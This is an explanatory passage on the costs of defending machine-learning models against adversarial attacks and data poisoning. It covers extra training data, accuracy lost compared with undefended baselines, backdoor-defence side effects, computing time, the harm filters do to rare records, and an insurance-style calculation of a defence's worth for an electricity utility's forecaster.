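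A learner that has seen one record of the first class can use that record's values as weights, multiplying each feature of a new input by the matching weight and adding up the results. The hidden pattern moves the sum 10,000 in the right direction, while the noise typically moves it only about 2,600 because errors in different features mostly cancel out. The classifier is therefore right more than 99.9% of the time.

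An attacker can keep the errors in the weights from cancelling out by pushing every feature against the sign of its weight. If each feature can move by up to 0.25, the attack lowers the total by a quarter of the sum of the weights' absolute values. That is about 10,200, enough to make just over half the answers wrong. Averaging four training records halves the noise in the weights. The same attack then lowers the total by only about 5,400, and nearly every answer stays correct.

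In general, the number of records needed for robustness grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better on this kind of data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds the same $\sqrt{d}$ growth for models that learn from examples in their input rather than by changing their parameters.

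Some data needs no extra training records for robustness. In a second example, every clean feature is exactly 1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so one record is again enough. Rounding failed for the utility because many of its true readings lie close to a rounding threshold. The handwritten digits in MNIST are mostly black and white, which may be why robustness is comparatively easy to achieve on them.

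Robust learning can need more data in particular cases, such as the first example, even though two 2026 papers appear to contradict this. One of them, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026), proves that robust and ordinary learning need the same number of records, up to a constant factor, for a guarantee that holds whatever the data look like. For a linear classifier with 10,000 features, that guarantee requires on the order of 10,000 records even without an attacker. The extra records in the first example number only around $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, so the guarantee already allows for them.

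The method behind the new result trains many robust models on random subsets of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reached the same conclusion for cases where a perfectly robust classifier exists, but also proved that the number of models can be a serious obstacle. For some families of classifiers with a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of 10, a learner that can only use robust training must run it at least 2,047 times, however much data it has. Both papers assume that each run finds the most robust model for its subset, which adversarial training can't guarantee for a neural network.

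### Compared with what?

The measured loss of accuracy depends on the undefended model used for comparison. In VanillaBench, Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with several undefended models. The table gives the average loss in clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Loss against the same or a similar design | Loss against exactly the same design | Loss against the best undefended model |
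|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) | 12.01 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) | 17.88 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) | 29.47 |

Comparing adversarially trained models with undefended models of the same design comes closest to isolating the effect of the training. But Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 models. For another 94 the baseline is a similar network, and two models have no match. The best undefended model is a more useful baseline for a buyer who could choose it instead.

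The approximate matches seem to inflate the CIFAR-100 figure. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed loss of 20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. VanillaBench lists that accuracy for the substitute network on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The loss would be 5.6 points if the baseline were a common undefended network with 80.75% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The average of 13.96 for exact matches is therefore more believable than 17.47, although it covers only ten models.

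Some comparisons may instead understate the loss of accuracy. About a quarter of the robust models in the larger CIFAR-10 group were trained on extra data, which could also have improved an undefended model.

The accuracy lost on clean images also depends on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) compares a new method with plain adversarial training on networks that recognise where a photograph was taken. On one network, the new method kept 47.3% accuracy under attack and lost 4.6 points on clean images. Plain adversarial training exceeded 47.3% under attack only when it lost 14.3 points on clean images.

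Backdoor defences have a similar baseline problem, because researchers usually measure how much the defences lower accuracy on a poisoned model. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) also ran eight defences on nearly identical models that had no backdoor. Seven lowered accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points. The eighth, Anti-Backdoor Learning, ruined most of the clean models in a wider test. These losses matter to a defender who doesn't know whether the data are poisoned.

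Xu and colleagues also found that a training setting could make a defence appear to improve accuracy. For three attacks, a public test suite never lowered the learning rate during training, so the networks were unusually inaccurate before any defence was applied. Fine-tuning then improved them whether or not they had a backdoor. In one set-up, three defences appeared to raise a clean model's accuracy by 1.84 points on average, but with the usual learning-rate schedule they lowered it by 0.78.

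With SafeTime, forecasting error on clean data was lower than a poisoned forecaster's, but about 3% higher than that of a forecaster trained on clean data.

### Computing time

Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch of data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that adversarial training with $K$ attack steps repeats both passes $K$ more times, so it takes about $K+1$ times as much computation. With ten steps, the utility's two-hour training would take about 22 hours. Bartoldson and colleagues put the factor for ten steps at nine rather than eleven, probably because an attack step doesn't need gradients for the parameters. Predictions take no longer than they do after ordinary training.

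Several methods make adversarial training faster. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) uses each backward pass both to update the parameters and to strengthen the attack. It repeats each batch several times and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the data, so the total training time is close to that of ordinary training. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) selects a fifth of the images for adversarial training, which cut the training time on CIFAR-100 from 36.6 to 16.0 minutes.

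Partition voting shifts computation from training to prediction, because every prediction needs all $k$ models. Wang and Feizi compensated by making each network narrower. The computation in most layers grows with the square of their width, so dividing the width by $\sqrt{k}$ should keep the total across all $k$ models constant. With 16 models, total training time fell from 5.3 to 2.9 hours, but classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15. Very narrow networks don't get the full reduction in computation, partly because the final layer for 1,000 classes shrinks more slowly. Mohgaonkar and colleagues recommend a low to medium number of parts when the individual models are already robust.

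Hourly forecasting leaves plenty of time to run 16 small models. Randomised smoothing is harder to fit into the hour because it may need 100,000 passes through the model to certify one prediction, while repairing live readings adds only milliseconds. For most utilities, the extra training will probably cost less than the loss of forecast accuracy.

### Who pays for deleted records?

Filters and trimming remove unusual records, some of which are genuine. Suppose a year of data contains ten heatwave days, and a filter deletes the most unusual 5% of days. That is 18 days, which could include all ten heatwave days. Suppose also that the forecaster's average error was 20 megawatts on every kind of day before filtering, and that filtering raises it to 80 on heatwave days only. The average error over the whole year rises to just 21.6 megawatts. A report that gives only this yearly average would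 make the filter seem nearly harmless, although the error has quadrupled on the days when a shortage is most dangerous.

Yang and colleagues warn that overall accuracy can hide errors on rare classes, and suggest requiring a defence to preserve accuracy on each class. A utility could report its errors separately for heatwaves, holidays and each substation.

A filter often harms different people from those it helps most. Protection against poisoning helps all the utility's customers, but much of the harm from deleting heatwave data falls on those who lose power in a heatwave. A town whose load depends on one factory can be harmed in the same way if the filter flags the factory's working pattern as an attack. The utility can reduce this harm by giving flagged records less weight instead of deleting them, but any false records among them then keep some influence on the model.

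### When is a defence worth its cost?

Bunzel compares the lost accuracy to an insurance premium. Let $C$ be what a defence costs each day, $L$ the loss from a day of attack without it, $L'$ the loss from such a day with it, and $q$ the probability of an attack on any given day. The defence is worth having if

$$q\,(L - L') > C.$$

These numbers are invented for illustration. As before, the utility pays an extra \$150 for each megawatt-hour it failed to buy in advance and loses \$30 on each one it bought unnecessarily. If ordinary errors are equally common in both directions, an extra megawatt of error costs \$90 an hour on average. A defence that raises the average error from 20 to 21 megawatts then costs \$2,160 a day.

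An attack that keeps the forecast 50 megawatts too low costs \$180,000 a day. If the defence reduces this loss to \$45,000, it saves \$135,000 on each day of attack. It pays for itself if

$$q > \frac{2{,}160}{135{,}000} = 1.6\%,$$

or about six days of attack a year. If the defence raised the average error by three megawatts instead of one, the threshold would be about 18 days.

If an attack could cause a blackout costing \$20 million, and the defence would prevent it, the threshold falls sharply to about 0.01%, or one such attack every 25 years.

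Nobody can estimate $q$ well from past attacks, partly because attackers choose their targets and may prefer a utility they know is undefended. But the utility only has to judge whether attacks are likely to be more frequent than the threshold, which is much easier when the threshold is one attack in 25 years than when it is six a year.
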